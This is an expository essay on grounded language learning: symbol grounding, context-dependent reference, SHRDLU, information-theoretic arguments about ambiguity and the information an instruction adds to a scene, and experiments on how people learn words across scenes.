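# Grounded language learning in agents and context-dependent meaning

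## Words, scenes and the kinds of context-dependence

Grounded language learning is the study of how an agent learns to connect words with the world it perceives and acts in. The agent may be a child, a character in a simulated house or a robot arm in a real kitchen. It usually hears a sentence in a scene it shares with the speaker, and people who share a scene leave a lot unsaid. This raises the questions of how the surroundings determine what the words mean, and how much grammar the agent still needs once they do.

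The instruction "put the small one over there" means different things in different scenes. Suppose a cook says it to a helper standing in front of two saucepans, and tips her head toward the stove. "The small one" is the smaller saucepan and "there" is a free burner. If someone says the same words in a half-furnished bedroom with two wardrobes, while looking at the wall by the window, "the small one" is the smaller wardrobe, which is many times the size of the large saucepan, and "there" is a stretch of floor. Even "put" calls for different movements, because a wardrobe is too heavy to lift with one hand. The words have the same dictionary meanings in both rooms, but the helper gets the noun behind "one" from what is in view, the standard for "small" from comparing the objects, and the place from the speaker's nod or gaze.

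An expression's referent is the object, place or event it picks out on a given occasion. The large saucepan is a distractor, an object in the scene that a hearer could mistake for the referent. Extra-linguistic context is everything outside the words that bears on their meaning, including visible objects, possible actions, the speaker's goal and recent events. Context-dependent meaning is meaning that the words alone do not fix and that changes with the situation.

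### Two things called grounding

In AI, grounding usually means the link between a word and the things, properties or actions in the world that people use it for. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything to the computer itself, and not only to the people who read its output. He defined a symbol system as one that combines tokens by rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. He compared such a system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more Chinese. He thought this was difficult but conceivable for someone who already has a first language, because codebreakers do something similar when they use their own language and experience to decipher ancient scripts. But he thought it was impossible for a learner with no first language, and a purely symbolic model of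 the mind is in that learner's position.

His solution starts with the senses. The agent first keeps analog copies of what reaches its sensory surfaces, such as the shapes that horses cast on a retina, and uses them to judge how alike two horses look. A learning mechanism, for which he suggested a neural network, then extracts the features that distinguish horses from anything they could be confused with. The name "horse" attaches to the detector for those features. Once "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded this way, the agent can define "zebra" as "horse" and "stripes" together, and could recognise a zebra without ever having seen one. This definition already relies on combining words, but only in a simple way, since "stripes and horse" would mean the same thing.

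Harnad added in a footnote that this was strictly a problem for models of the mind, and that an AI system could do its job without intrinsic meaning, though he suspected robots and machine vision would benefit from grounding. Researchers still disagree about grounding. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) treats text as ungrounded in Harnad's sense, and *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) lists grounding among the constraints on general intelligence. By contrast, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes five senses of grounding and treats referential grounding, the connection between a representation and a thing in the world, as the central one. In their view, Harnad's link to sensory images does not provide this connection, because it ties one inner representation to another without explaining how either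 refers to the horse. They argue that some language models can have referential grounding after training on text alone, particularly after fine-tuning on human feedback, and that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

This dispute concerns how the word "horse" comes to stand for horses. If someone tells an agent to "saddle the horse" in a stable with six horses, the agent must also work out which horse is meant, and even perfect grounding of the word "horse" will not solve that problem.

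Psychologists of conversation use "grounding" in a different sense. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) describe it as the joint work by which two people make sure that what one of them said has become part of their common ground, meaning their mutual knowledge and assumptions. In one recorded exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She repeats "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan uttered a question at the start but did not succeed in asking it until Barbara had checked it with him. People stop checking when they believe they understand each other well enough for their current purpose.

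The two processes can interact. When Alan calls his feet "my dogs", the link between the word "dogs" and the animals doesn't help Barbara understand him. The two of them need a mutual belief that he means his feet. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the general point that two speakers may have tied the same word to the world differently, so they have to calibrate their use of it. Still, "building common ground" is the clearer name for the conversational process, and it leaves "grounding" free for the link between word and world.

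### How the situation changes what words pick out

Homonyms are the simplest case. Words like "bat" and "bank" have a few fixed meanings that the hearer already knows, and the hearer has to choose one. At a baseball game, "bat" in "hand me the bat" almost certainly means the club, not the animal. None of the other cases in this group offers a short list of meanings known in advance.

An indexical, such as "I", "here" or "this", has a single meaning and no limit on its referents. The standard account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* sets out, comes from the philosopher David Kaplan. He separated an expression's character, the rule that every competent speaker knows, from its content, which is what the rule yields on a particular occasion. A context, for Kaplan, includes at least an agent, a time, a location and a possible world. Writing *c* for the context, the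 rules are short:

- content of "I" in *c* = the agent of *c*
- content of "here" in *c* = the location of *c*
- content of "now" in *c* = the time of *c*

If Mary and John both say "I am a philosopher", their sentences have the same character but different contents, so Mary can be right while John is wrong.

The rule is harder to state for "that", or for "there" when somebody gestures. Kaplan first held that the speaker's pointing fixes the referent. He later decided that the intention behind the pointing fixes it, and that the gesture only makes the intention visible. Colin McGinn proposed that "that cup" refers to the first cup on the line extending from the speaker's finger. A robot with a decent camera could compute this line. But Jeffrey King has pointed out that a vague wave of the hand takes in many objects at once, and that speakers often say "that" without gesturing at all. In such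 cases an agent has to work out what the speaker has in mind, which is much harder than tracing a line.

Relative adjectives need a standard of comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Susan, a philosopher and professional basketball player, who may be tall for a philosopher but not for a basketball player. Similarly, a 5 cm block is "the larger block" when it sits next to a 3 cm block, but if an 8 cm block replaces the 3 cm one, the phrase refers to the 8 cm block instead. Philosophers disagree about whether the content of the word itself changes with context. Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore hold that "tall" has the same content everywhere and that speakers merely convey something richer with it. On either theory, an agent that has to fetch the larger block needs to know which blocks are being compared.

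Spatial terms such as "left" depend on a viewpoint. When two people face each other across a table, the cup on the speaker's left is on the hearer's right, so "the cup on the left" could mean either of two cups, even though both people see the same ones. Hearers need some way to choose when the viewpoints conflict.

Speakers also leave out details that depend on context. "Tipper is ready" means that Tipper is ready for something, but the sentence doesn't specify what. A teacher who says that every student has a pencil means the students in her class. Instructions often have such gaps, as in "wipe it down and put everything back", which leaves out the surface, the cloth and where things go. These omissions are harmless as long as the hearer can look. In *A Paradigm for Situated and Goal-Driven Language Learning*, Gauthier and Mordatch (2016) imagine an agent that knows its world only through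 text and is carrying a box of eggs. It asks whether there is a table nearby, learns that there is one to its left and puts the eggs down. The table is missing a leg, so the eggs slide off and break. To be safe, the agent would have had to ask about the legs, then the material, then whether the table was on fire, all of which it could have seen at a glance.

### A ladder of linguistic structure

Linguistic structure is what an utterance carries beyond its set of words: word order, grammatical marking, and the way phrases nest and combine. Testing how much structure an agent needs requires first defining distinct levels of it. For each level, the table shows what a hearer retains and gives two messages that the hearer would confuse.

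| Level | What the hearer retains | Messages the hearer cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Single word | One word, such as "pyramid" | "Lift the red pyramid" and "lift the green pyramid" |
| Bag of words | Which words occur, in no order | "Put the pyramid on the block" and "put the block on the pyramid" |
| Ordered words | The main words in sequence, without endings or small grammatical words | "The squirrel saw Sally" and "the squirrel was seen by Sally" |
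| Grammatical marking | Endings and words such as "was" and "by" as well | "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", in its two readings |
| Nested phrases | Which words group together | None of the pairs above |

By the definition just given, the two lowest levels contain no structure. The readings in the fourth row have the same order and marking and differ only in grouping. Either the blue pyramid is on the block and should go in the box, or the block is in the box and the blue pyramid should go on it.

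The levels don't form a strict sequence in every language. Latin marks who bit whom with noun endings, so a bag of Latin words can preserve that information, which English usually conveys through word order. The sequence works well enough for English instructions.

For a given set of scenes and tasks, an agent then needs only the lowest level of structure at which it does as well as it would with the full sentence. That level depends heavily on the scenes. If the room holds one pyramid and one open box, the words "box", "pyramid" and "put" are enough in any order, because the box does not fit into the pyramid. If the room also holds a block that can go under the pyramid or on a larger block, word order begins to matter. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, quantifies this trade-off between scene and message. The agent still needs the scene even with a full parse, because a parse of "put the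 small one over there" does not show whether "the small one" is the wardrobe or the saucepan.

### SHRDLU

The double reading of the blue-pyramid sentence comes from SHRDLU, the first working system of this kind, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971), the original report, describes a simulated robot with one hand and a notional eye, facing a table with toy blocks, pyramids and a box. A journal account followed in 1972. When a person typed English sentences, the program moved the blocks on a display, answered questions, and printed a request for clarification if it could not determine what a phrase meant. It had a vocabulary of about 200 words and took 5 to 20 seconds to process each sentence.

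Earlier programs for understanding language mostly stored their knowledge as lists of rules and patterns. Winograd wrote the grammar, the word meanings and the facts about blocks as procedures that could call one another before a sentence was fully analysed. When the parser had assembled a phrase, a semantic routine checked whether it made sense, and then, where possible, a deductive program checked it against the system's stored facts about the world, including the current positions of the blocks. SHRDLU used these checks to interpret the sentence about the blue pyramid. Grammar alone gave no reason to prefer either reading, but the one with a pyramid already on the block did not fit the current scene, so the program rejected it and put the pyramid on the block in the box.

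The sample dialogue covers several kinds of context-dependence. Told to grasp "the pyramid" when the scene held three, the program replied that it did not understand which one was meant. A few lines later, after listing a blue pyramid among the contents of the box, it took "the pyramid" to mean that one. It read "a small one" as a small block because the person had just asked about a large block. When the person asked "what color is it?" right after an answer that mentioned the green pyramid, the program looked for another referent, on the ground that nobody asks the colour of something that has just been called green. That step depends on an assumption about why people ask questions, which neither the grammar nor the positions of the blocks would supply.

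SHRDLU, though, provides little evidence about how much structure an agent needs. Winograd gave it a comprehensive grammar from the start and did not report runs without it. He also gave it a database of every object's size, shape, colour and location before the conversation began, so it never had to see anything. Its words were ungrounded by Harnad's standard, since "block" was linked only to entries in that database. It could still resolve references against a scene, which is a good reason to keep grounding and context-dependence separate. It also learned almost nothing about language for itself. A person could define a new word such as "steeple" in terms of blocks and pyramids, but Winograd had supplied the rules it used to understand the definition.

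### Learning a language and using one

Half a century later, *Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) gave the best-known summary of the case for learning from the world instead of from hand-written rules or text alone. It sorts language research into five "World Scopes" according to what the learner has access to: a curated corpus, the written internet, perception, action in an environment, and social life. Its example is the question of whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. From a small corpus, a learner may gather that all three are nouns for things one can hold. From the internet, it can also learn that oranges and baseballs roll. With sight, it may notice how far each one deforms. By handling them, it learns that an orange and a baseball have a similar texture and weight, while an orange and a banana both have a peel and are edible.

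The social level concerns purpose. The example, from the philosopher J. L. Austin, is the word "BULL" painted on a fence. A walker who reads it as a warning and works out that the bull is on the far side relies on an assumption about why someone painted it there.

Bisk and colleagues also expected diminishing returns from ever more text, a prediction that has not held up well. In 2023 Coelho Mollo and Millière noted that language models often gave plausible answers to questions that earlier critics had expected a text-only learner to fail, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Such answers weaken the claim that one cannot learn to talk sensibly about objects without having encountered them, though they do not prove that the word "coconut" is grounded.

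An agent might learn every word it knows from books and still need the scene to work out which saucepan "the small one" refers to, because no amount of text can supply the positions of the saucepans this morning. The amount of structure needed to learn a language is therefore separate from the amount needed to use it. A learner who does not yet know the words faces an extra difficulty. As the philosopher W. V. Quine argued, a new word could in principle name any object, part or property in view, though grammar may help to narrow the options. A hearer who already knows the words only has to choose among the possibilities the scene allows.

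Experimenters can test separately whether an agent needs word order to learn and whether it relies on word order once trained. If they train an agent on normal sentences and scramble the word order only in the final test, a drop in success shows that the trained agent was relying on order, or at least that scrambled input disrupted it. If they scramble the words from the start of training, a drop shows that learning itself needed the order. The results may well differ, because an agent could need word order to learn what "on" means but later manage without it in kitchens where pans go on stoves and never the reverse.

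Task success is the natural measure for both, and Gauthier and Mordatch define understanding by it, saying that an agent understands language only when it can use language productively to reach its goals. Success is evidence of understanding only if the agent actually used the language it was given. If the kitchen contains one pan and one stove, an agent can succeed while ignoring the instruction. Bisk and colleagues raised the same problem for perception. They would not credit a learner with perception if it could do its task blind, and they warned that tasks with pictures added sometimes do not require the pictures. Similarly, if an agent can do its task without the instruction, there is reason to doubt that its success shows it understands language.

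## How much a message must say when the context is known

In the kitchen with one pan and one stove, the instruction adds nothing to what the agent can see. In a kitchen with more objects, it would add something, and information theory gives a way to measure how much. The same measure helps explain why people can leave so much unsaid without confusing each other.

### Entropy with and without a context

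Entropy measures how uncertain a hearer is, on average, about what a speaker means. Its unit is the bit, the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely meanings. Four equally likely meanings take two bits and eight take three. In general, if P(m) is the probability of meaning m,

H(M) = −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m)

Uneven odds lower the entropy. Suppose a cook who says "pass me the jar" wants the salt nine times out of ten and the sugar otherwise. The entropy is then only about 0.47 bits, since a helper who always hands over the salt will usually be right.

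The helper can do better by noticing what the cook is making. Say she makes stew four days out of five and always wants salt for it, while on the fifth day she bakes and wants salt and sugar equally often. The uncertainty is zero on stew days and one bit on baking days, which averages 0.2 bits. This average is the conditional entropy of the meaning M given the context C:

H(M|C) = −Σ P(c) Σ P(m|c) log₂ P(m|c)

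Knowing the context reduces the uncertainty from 0.47 bits to 0.2 on average, but it can increase it in particular cases. On a baking day, a helper who knows what is in the oven is less sure which jar to pass than someone who doesn't.

Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, built an argument about language on this difference. The linguist Noam Chomsky had cited ambiguity as a sign that language is not well designed for communication. They reply that an efficient language has to be ambiguous:

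1. Context is informative about meaning. For them, context includes the conversation so far, the physical situation and general knowledge of the world.
2. It follows mathematically that H(M|C) is less than H(M).
3. A hearer who knows the context needs only H(M|C) bits from the words. A language that is unambiguous out of context supplies H(M) bits, so part of every message repeats what the hearer already has. An efficient language drops that part.
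4. Claude Shannon's source coding theorem implies that a message of H(M|C) bits cannot remove H(M) bits of uncertainty. Anyone who examines the words away from their context will therefore find them ambiguous.

The argument applies to any kind of meaning, from the senses of a word to the parses of a sentence, but it doesn't imply that every ambiguity is useful. Piantadosi and colleagues say that a language could also leave out information that the context doesn't supply.

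### Eight objects

A speaker wants one of eight objects that differ in colour (red or blue), shape (cube or ball) and size (large or small). If the hearer has no idea which one, the message must supply three bits, as "large red cube" does with one word for each property. If the choice is instead between just two of these objects, on a table where both people can see them, the message needs to supply only one bit, whichever two they are.

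English speakers can save the other two bits by leaving words out. "The red one" is enough to pick out a red cube next to a blue cube, and because any two of the objects differ in at least one property, one word is always enough if it is the right one. But the speaker still needs all six words, because the property that separates the objects changes from pair to pair. "Red" and "blue" alone would separate only 16 of the 28 possible pairs, since both objects have the same colour in the other 12.

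The relative words "higher" and "lower" are enough for all 28 pairs if both people have learned the same ranking of the eight objects. Each word then identifies one of the two objects in view, and each message carries exactly one bit. Out of context, "higher" could refer to any object except the lowest in the ranking. If every pair is equally likely to be on the table, someone who overhears the word without seeing the table starts with three bits of uncertainty about which object is meant and still has about 2.6 afterwards.

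The two-word code fails when a third object is added to the table. The hearer now needs log₂ 3 bits, about 1.58, to identify the intended object, and one word from a vocabulary of two supplies at most 1. "Higher" can stand for the highest object and "lower" for the lowest, but no word is left for the middle one. Researchers use invented languages and signalling simulations, such as those in *Context-dependent communication under environmental constraints* (2023), to study whether people or artificial agents arrive at context-dependent codes without help.

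### Whether real vocabularies fit the argument

Piantadosi and colleagues saw no way to test the entropy argument on real languages, because it predicts only that ambiguity exists, so they tested a companion argument about effort. If two meanings rarely share contexts, like a run in baseball and a run in a pair of tights, a language can use the easier of two available words for both. This saves effort whenever someone expresses the meaning that would otherwise have needed the harder word. The argument therefore predicts that easy words have more meanings than difficult ones.

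The main test used a dictionary database with 65,417 distinct spoken forms for English, 310,668 for German and 277,522 for Dutch. In all three languages, shorter and more frequent forms had more homophones, which are different words with the same sound. Forms built from common sound sequences also had more homophones in German and Dutch, but English showed a slight trend the other way. A second test counted the related senses of English nouns, verbs and adjectives. As predicted, words had more senses if they were shorter, more frequent or built from common sound sequences. A third test counted how many words each syllable occurs in. Short syllables occurred in more words in English and Dutch, but in fewer in German.

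It is hard to know what these correlations prove, because they can arise without anyone trying to communicate. Caplan, Kodner and Yang (2020), in *Miller's monkey updated*, wrote a program that strings sounds together according to the statistics of a language and assigns meanings at random. It has no speaker, listener or context, yet its vocabularies reproduced every significant correlation. Trott and Bergen (2020), in *Why do human languages have homophones?*, generated ten artificial vocabularies for each of five languages and found that short words had even more homophones in these vocabularies than in the real languages. No form in their English dictionary had more than 7 homophones, while the form with the most in each artificial English vocabulary had between 17 and 28. For Dutch, the maximum was 5 in the real dictionary and at least 72 in each artificial vocabulary.

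Trott and Bergen suggested that real languages may even avoid giving one form several meanings. Pimentel, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *On Homophony and Rényi Entropy*, objected that the program that generated the artificial vocabularies had fitted its training words too closely, which would make it produce the same forms too often. With a better model of the sounds, they found less homophony than chance predicts in English, more in Dutch and no clear difference in German. In *Languages are efficient, but for whom?*, Trott and Bergen (2022) used a different comparison across six languages and found that frequent forms had fewer homophones than their sounds and length would predict. The result held with the better kind of sound model. If speakers' convenience were the main pressure on a vocabulary, frequent forms should have had more homophones.

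So the dictionary counts do not show that languages reuse easy words because context makes reuse safe. They also do not affect the inequality between H(M|C) and H(M), which describes what an efficient code would look like rather than how English got its words.

Pimentel, Hall Maudslay and colleagues (2020), in *Speakers Fill Lexical Semantic Gaps with Context*, asked whether ambiguous words in running text occur in more informative sentences. They estimated each word's ambiguity, as the entropy of its meanings, and how hard the word is to predict from the rest of the sentence. If writers compensate for ambiguity, more ambiguous words should be easier to predict. When the team measured ambiguity by counting dictionary senses, they found this effect in five of six languages, all but Finnish. The correlations between ambiguity and difficulty of prediction were weak, between −0.07 and −0.14,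 so ambiguity accounts for at most 2% of the variation in difficulty. When they instead measured ambiguity by how widely a word's internal representations spread out in BERT, a language model, they found the effect in all 18 languages tested, with correlations from −0.31 in Portuguese to −0.55 in Yoruba.

The larger figures may be partly an artefact, as the team acknowledges, because BERT also supplied the estimates of predictability. Word frequency could also explain some of the result, since frequent words tend to have more senses and are easier to guess, and a simple correlation does not control for this. The context in this study was the rest of a Wikipedia sentence, whose reader cannot see the writer's surroundings. The result fits the idea that context supplies information that words would otherwise have to carry, but it is not direct evidence that a visible scene does so.

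### What an instruction can add to a scene

For an agent, the relevant uncertainty concerns what to do. Let V be the scene it sees, L the instruction and A the task it should carry out. The information that the instruction adds is the uncertainty about the task given the scene alone, minus whatever uncertainty remains once the agent has the instruction too:

I(A;L|V) = H(A|V) − H(A|V,L)

An instruction can therefore change the action only to the extent that the scene does not already determine it. The table lists three cases, under the assumption that the instruction and the scene together always determine the task.

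| Tasks that occur in the scene | Information the instruction adds | Best success rate without the words |
|---|---|---|
| Four, equally likely | 2 bits | 25% |
| Four, one of them 97% of the time and the others 1% each | 0.24 bits | 97% |
| One | 0 bits | 100% |

A speaker who followed the efficiency argument to the letter would say nothing at all in the last case.

In *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) derive a consequence of this formula for training robots by imitation. The policy, the network that chooses the robot's actions, assigns probabilities to possible actions, and training penalises it more the less probable it found the demonstrated action. The lowest average penalty a policy can reach is H(A|V,L) if it uses the scene and the words, and H(A|V) if it uses only the scene, a difference of I(A;L|V).

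In the scene with four equally likely tasks, a policy that ignores the instruction can do no better than assign each task a probability of one quarter, which gives it a penalty of two bits per demonstration. Training can remove that penalty only by making the policy depend on the instruction. In the scene with one task, a policy that ignores the instruction already has the lowest possible penalty, so training does not reward it for using the instruction.

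Instructions can look useful even in data where each setting has only one task. If a dataset covers ten equally common kitchens, each with a different task, the instruction predicts the task perfectly across the dataset and carries about 3.3 bits. But a picture of the kitchen carries the same 3.3 bits, so the instruction adds no information for a policy that sees the picture. More single-task kitchens would not change this, but a second task in each kitchen would, because the picture alone would no longer determine the task.

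Xu and colleagues also point out that the instruction can add no more information than H(L|V), the uncertainty about the instruction given the scene. They estimated this for one set of ten simulated robot tasks by training a classifier to guess the instruction from a single camera frame. The remaining entropy was practically zero, about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹. However, they drew the frames at random from whole demonstrations, and late frames may show the arm already at its target, so the figure could understate the uncertainty at the start of a task. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, call the problem "information collapse" and trace it to robot data in which people repeat one task in a fixed scene.

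A policy that used only the picture, only the instruction, or both would do equally well in the ten kitchens, so the inequality does not prove that a policy trained on such data will ignore language. Xu and colleagues expect the policy to rely on the picture because that solution is simpler, which is a plausible guess about how networks learn. The policies would behave differently only when someone gives a new instruction in an old kitchen.

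### Shared context and cheap inference

Piantadosi and colleagues assume that speaker and hearer have much the same expectations and are equally able to use the context. The code with "higher" and "lower" can fail when this assumption is false. Say the objects are numbered from 1 at the bottom of the ranking to 8 at the top. A speaker looking at objects 3 and 5 says "higher" to mean object 5, but a hearer who sees objects 5 and 7 from another angle picks up object 7, and neither notices the mistake. The full three-word name would have prevented it. However, Piantadosi and colleagues cite work by Juba, Kalai, Khanna and Sudan, who argue that ambiguity still allows shorter messages when the two sides' expectations differ by a limited amount.

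Speakers don't always include the words a listener needs to tell two things apart, even when both people can see them. Wasow (2015), in *Ambiguity Avoidance is Overrated*, reports experiments by Victor Ferreira and colleagues in which one person described a picture for another to find. Speakers added a word like "big" or "small" 99% of the time when the display held two flying bats of different sizes, but when it held a flying bat and a baseball bat, they added a distinguishing word only about 60% of the time and otherwise just said "bat". An agent that assumes every instruction is specific enough would have to guess which bat the speaker meant.

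Speakers drop sounds with little regard for whether the listener needs them. In "I have walked home" the word "have" already helps to mark the tense, whereas in "I walked home" only the verb's final consonant does. An efficient speaker would therefore drop that consonant more often in the first sentence, but Caplan and colleagues cite research by the sociolinguist William Labov and others which found that English speakers drop it equally often in both.

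The efficiency argument also depends on hearers being able to fill the gaps with little effort. Piantadosi and colleagues take this from the linguist Stephen Levinson, who held that "inference is cheap, articulation expensive", and they point to many experiments in which people use context quickly. But Caplan and colleagues cite others in which homophones gave listeners trouble even when the context was clear. The effort is probably small for people but may be larger for a robot, which has to recognise both objects and recall their ranking before it can use "higher". Any error in the robot's vision also becomes an error about what the speaker meant.

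### Noise and redundancy

The efficiency argument also assumes that the message arrives intact. A code without redundancy is unreliable when words can be lost. Suppose a large red cube and a small blue ball are on the table, and background noise independently wipes out each word with 10% probability. Any one word of "large red cube" is enough to identify the cube. If the speaker says only "red", the hearer gets nothing one time in ten, compared with one time in a thousand if she says the whole phrase. The two extra words, which would be redundant in a quiet room, make the message a hundred times less likely to fail.

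The NATO alphabet also uses longer messages to prevent mistakes. Pilots say "Bravo" and "Charlie", which take longer to say than the letter names B and C, because those names sound too alike over a bad radio. Pimentel, Hall Maudslay and colleagues assume that ordinary language does something similar. They suggest that words and sentences usually convey some of the same information about the meaning, so that a hearer who misses a piece can recover, and that a more informative sentence makes up for a more ambiguous word.

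Redundancy may also help people learn a language. Tal and Arnon (2022), in *Redundancy can benefit learning*, argue that redundant cues can make a language easier to learn even though they make it more complicated. In *Redundancy can hinder adult L2 grammar learning*, however, adult English speakers learned artificial languages in which word order already showed who did what to whom. Those whose language also had a case marker, an ending that repeated this information, learned less. The participants were all adult beginners, so children or more advanced learners could still benefit.

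### Bits and grammatical form

Entropy gives the amount of information the words must carry, but speakers can express the same amount in very different ways. In the ranking code, a speaker could mark the middle of three objects with a new word, "middle". Or she could say both of her existing words, in either order, and let the pair mean "higher than one and lower than the other". The second option needs only a convention about what the pair means, with no new word and no rule about word order.

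Identifying one of four ranked objects takes two bits. One speaker might have a separate word for each position in the ranking and say only that word. Another might say two words, where the first selects the upper or lower pair and the second selects one object from that pair. For her, "higher, lower" means the second-highest object and "lower, higher" means the third-highest. Both speakers send two bits, but only the second uses grammar to do it. A hearer who knows which words she said but not their order can't tell those two objects apart.

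Human languages differ in the same way. Latin uses noun endings to show who did what to whom, while English uses word order, and this choice doesn't change the number of bits. Many languages mark the relation more than once, but *How redundant is language really?* (2022) notes that case marking and word order also trade off against each other.

Wasow observes that languages generally tolerate ambiguity, but that the main exception is who did what to whom. Every language he knows of has some grammatical means of marking this relation, whereas grammars do not routinely prevent ambiguities such as who had the telescope in "we saw a man with a telescope". He attributes the exception to how central the relation is to what people want to say. Conditional entropy suggests a further reason. If a hearer learns only that the words were "man", "bear" and "killed", general knowledge leaves real doubt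 about whether the man or the bear died, so the sentence has to make this clear. In a room with one pyramid and one open box, the words "box", "pyramid" and "put" leave no doubt about which object goes in which, so their order adds no information.

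## What people can learn about words from scenes alone

A hearer in a room with one pyramid and one open box can ignore word order only because she already knows what "pyramid", "box" and "put" mean. A learner first has to work out these meanings, most obviously from the scenes in which other people use the words.

Quine argued that scenes alone don't settle what a word means. In his example, retold in *Rapid Word Learning Under Uncertainty via Cross-Situational Statistics* (Yu and Smith, 2007), an anthropologist hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing toward a field. The word could mean the rabbit, its ears, the grass or the whole field. Hearing the word used around more rabbits will rule out the grass, but not the ears, because every rabbit has them. *Early Word Learning Through Communicative Inference* (Frank, 2019) makes the more general claim that any body of evidence about a word's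 use fits infinitely many meanings.

In *Seeking Meaning*, Chen, Zhang and Yu (2025) divide the difficulty into two parts. The learner must find what the word refers to, and then work out which description of it the word expresses. For example, someone who sees a mother move a toy dog's tail, and knows that the new word refers to this action, still can't tell whether it means "touch", "move" or "shake".

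People don't consider every possible meaning. *Propose but verify* (Trueswell, Medina and colleagues, 2013) cites experiments in which toddlers and adults took a new word to name a whole object rather than a part of it. This preference rules out the rabbit's ears, but it doesn't help people choose between several whole objects in view.

### Counting across scenes

A learner can decide which of several objects a word refers to by comparing scenes, which psychologists call cross-situational learning. Suppose she hears "fep" and "noom" while looking at a cup and a whisk, then "fep" and "tiv" with a cup and a sieve, and then "noom" and "tiv" with a whisk and a sieve, and nobody points at any of the objects. The table counts how often each word and object occurred together.

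| Word | Cup | Whisk | Sieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fep" | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "noom" | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| "tiv" | 1 | 1 | 2 |

After the first scene, all four pairings are equally likely. After the second, "fep" and the cup have occurred together twice, more often than any other pairing. A learner who assumes that each object has only one name can now work out the other two words, because if "fep" is the cup, "noom" must be the whisk and "tiv" the sieve. Without that assumption, she needs the third scene.

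Yu and Smith tested whether adults can learn 18 invented words at a time from scenes alone. Their 38 students saw pictures of uncommon objects, such as a rasp and a facial sauna, while a synthetic voice spoke the words. Each word occurred six times, always with its object on the screen, and training took less than six minutes. The students were then tested on each word by choosing among four pictures, so guessing would give 4.5 correct answers out of 18. When each training trial had two words and two pictures, they got more than 16 right. With three of each, they got more than 13, and with four of each, which allows 16 pairings per trial, they got almost 10. Many had said before the test that they were sure they had learned nothing.

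A second experiment, with 28 students and four words per trial, varied the size of the vocabulary. Students learned 5.1 of 9 words after eight repetitions, 5.5 of 9 after twelve, and 9.5 of 18 after six. The larger vocabulary was no harder because words appeared with the same wrong objects less often. With nine objects, a wrong object appeared on 37.5% of a word's trials on average, while with 18, the wrong objects that appeared with a word at all did so on about 25% of its trials.

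These scores are impressive, but the experimenters had made the task much easier. They showed the objects in four separate photographs, used the same photograph of each object every time, and never presented a word without its object. Almost all the students also assumed that each object had only one word. The results show that adults can keep track of which words and objects occur together once they have a short list of candidates.

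### One guess or many

The students' final scores do not show whether they remembered anything like the whole table. Trueswell and colleagues argue for a simpler procedure called "propose but verify". The learner makes one guess, checks it the next time the word occurs, and keeps it unless the scene contradicts it. If the right object is always present, only the right guess survives every check, so this learner succeeds too.

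The two procedures lead to different choices after a wrong guess. Suppose the learner decides in the first scene that "fep" means the whisk, but the second scene has no whisk. If she kept the counts, she will now choose the cup, which she has seen with "fep" twice. If she kept only her guess, she has forgotten that the cup was in the first scene and is as likely to choose the sieve.

In *How words can and cannot be learned by observation* (2011), Medina, Snedeker and colleagues showed adults muted 40-second videos of parents talking to their infants. A nonsense word replaced a word the parent had said, and the adults guessed its meaning. After a wrong guess, they were right about the next video for that word 11% of the time. People who saw the same videos with no earlier exposure were right 9% of the time, so those who had guessed wrong had learned almost nothing from the earlier video, even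 when most viewers had found it clear.

The order of the videos also mattered. Each word had five videos, one of them much more informative than the rest. Participants who saw the informative one first gave the right final answer for 37% of words, and those who saw it third or last did significantly worse. A learner who added up the evidence from all five would have reached the same answer in any order. Trueswell and colleagues later found signs that learners keep only a single guess about a word's meaning, even with simple pictures on a screen.

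Eye movements in other experiments suggest that people do retain more than one possible meaning for a word. *Unlearning Incorrect Associations in Word Learning* (Roembke and McMurray, 2025) describes an earlier study by the same researchers in which each of eight words appeared with a particular wrong object on 60% of its trials. Learners looked at that object more than at a random one, even when they clicked on the correct one. In the new experiments, adults first saw each word with two objects across trials and then learned from feedback which was right. Weak wrong associations faded quickly, but adults kept looking at the strongly associated wrong objects after reaching ceiling accuracy, which is hard to explain if they had stored only one meaning.

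Yurovsky and Frank (2015), in *An Integrative Account of Constraints on Cross-Situational Learning*, concluded from two large experiments that neither account is sufficient and that learning has elements of both. Their model adds limits on memory and attention to the counts. *Cross-Situational Learning* also describes a continuum, in which learners strictly eliminate candidates when there are few and track rough frequencies when there are many or when different words are interleaved. Memory limits are probably the best explanation. People can remember a second candidate when they see four pictures on a blank screen, but much less easily when the scene is somebody's living room. The single guesses that Trueswell and colleagues found with simple pictures are still hard to explain this way.

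### Guessing a muted word

Real scenes give an observer little information about which word a speaker is using. *Human Simulations of Vocabulary Learning* (Gillette, Gleitman and colleagues, 1998; published as a journal article in 1999) introduced the human simulation paradigm, in which adults watch muted video of a parent and guess the word. The researchers filmed mothers playing with children of 18 to 24 months and picked the 24 nouns and 24 verbs that the mothers used most. They showed 84 undergraduates silent clips with a beep wherever the mother had said the target word. After six beeps, the undergraduates had identified 45% of the nouns and 15% of the verbs. Nobody identified "know", "think", "like", "love", "say", "have", "make" or "pop".

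The gap between nouns and verbs depends more on how visible a word's meaning is than on word class itself. Other students rated how easily each word brought an image to mind. These ratings predicted which words viewers would guess, and once Gillette and colleagues controlled for them, word class had no detectable effect. Medina and colleagues later found that at least half the viewers guessed the word for only 7% of randomly chosen videos, and none of that 7% was for a verb. For 90% of the videos, fewer than a third of viewers guessed it.

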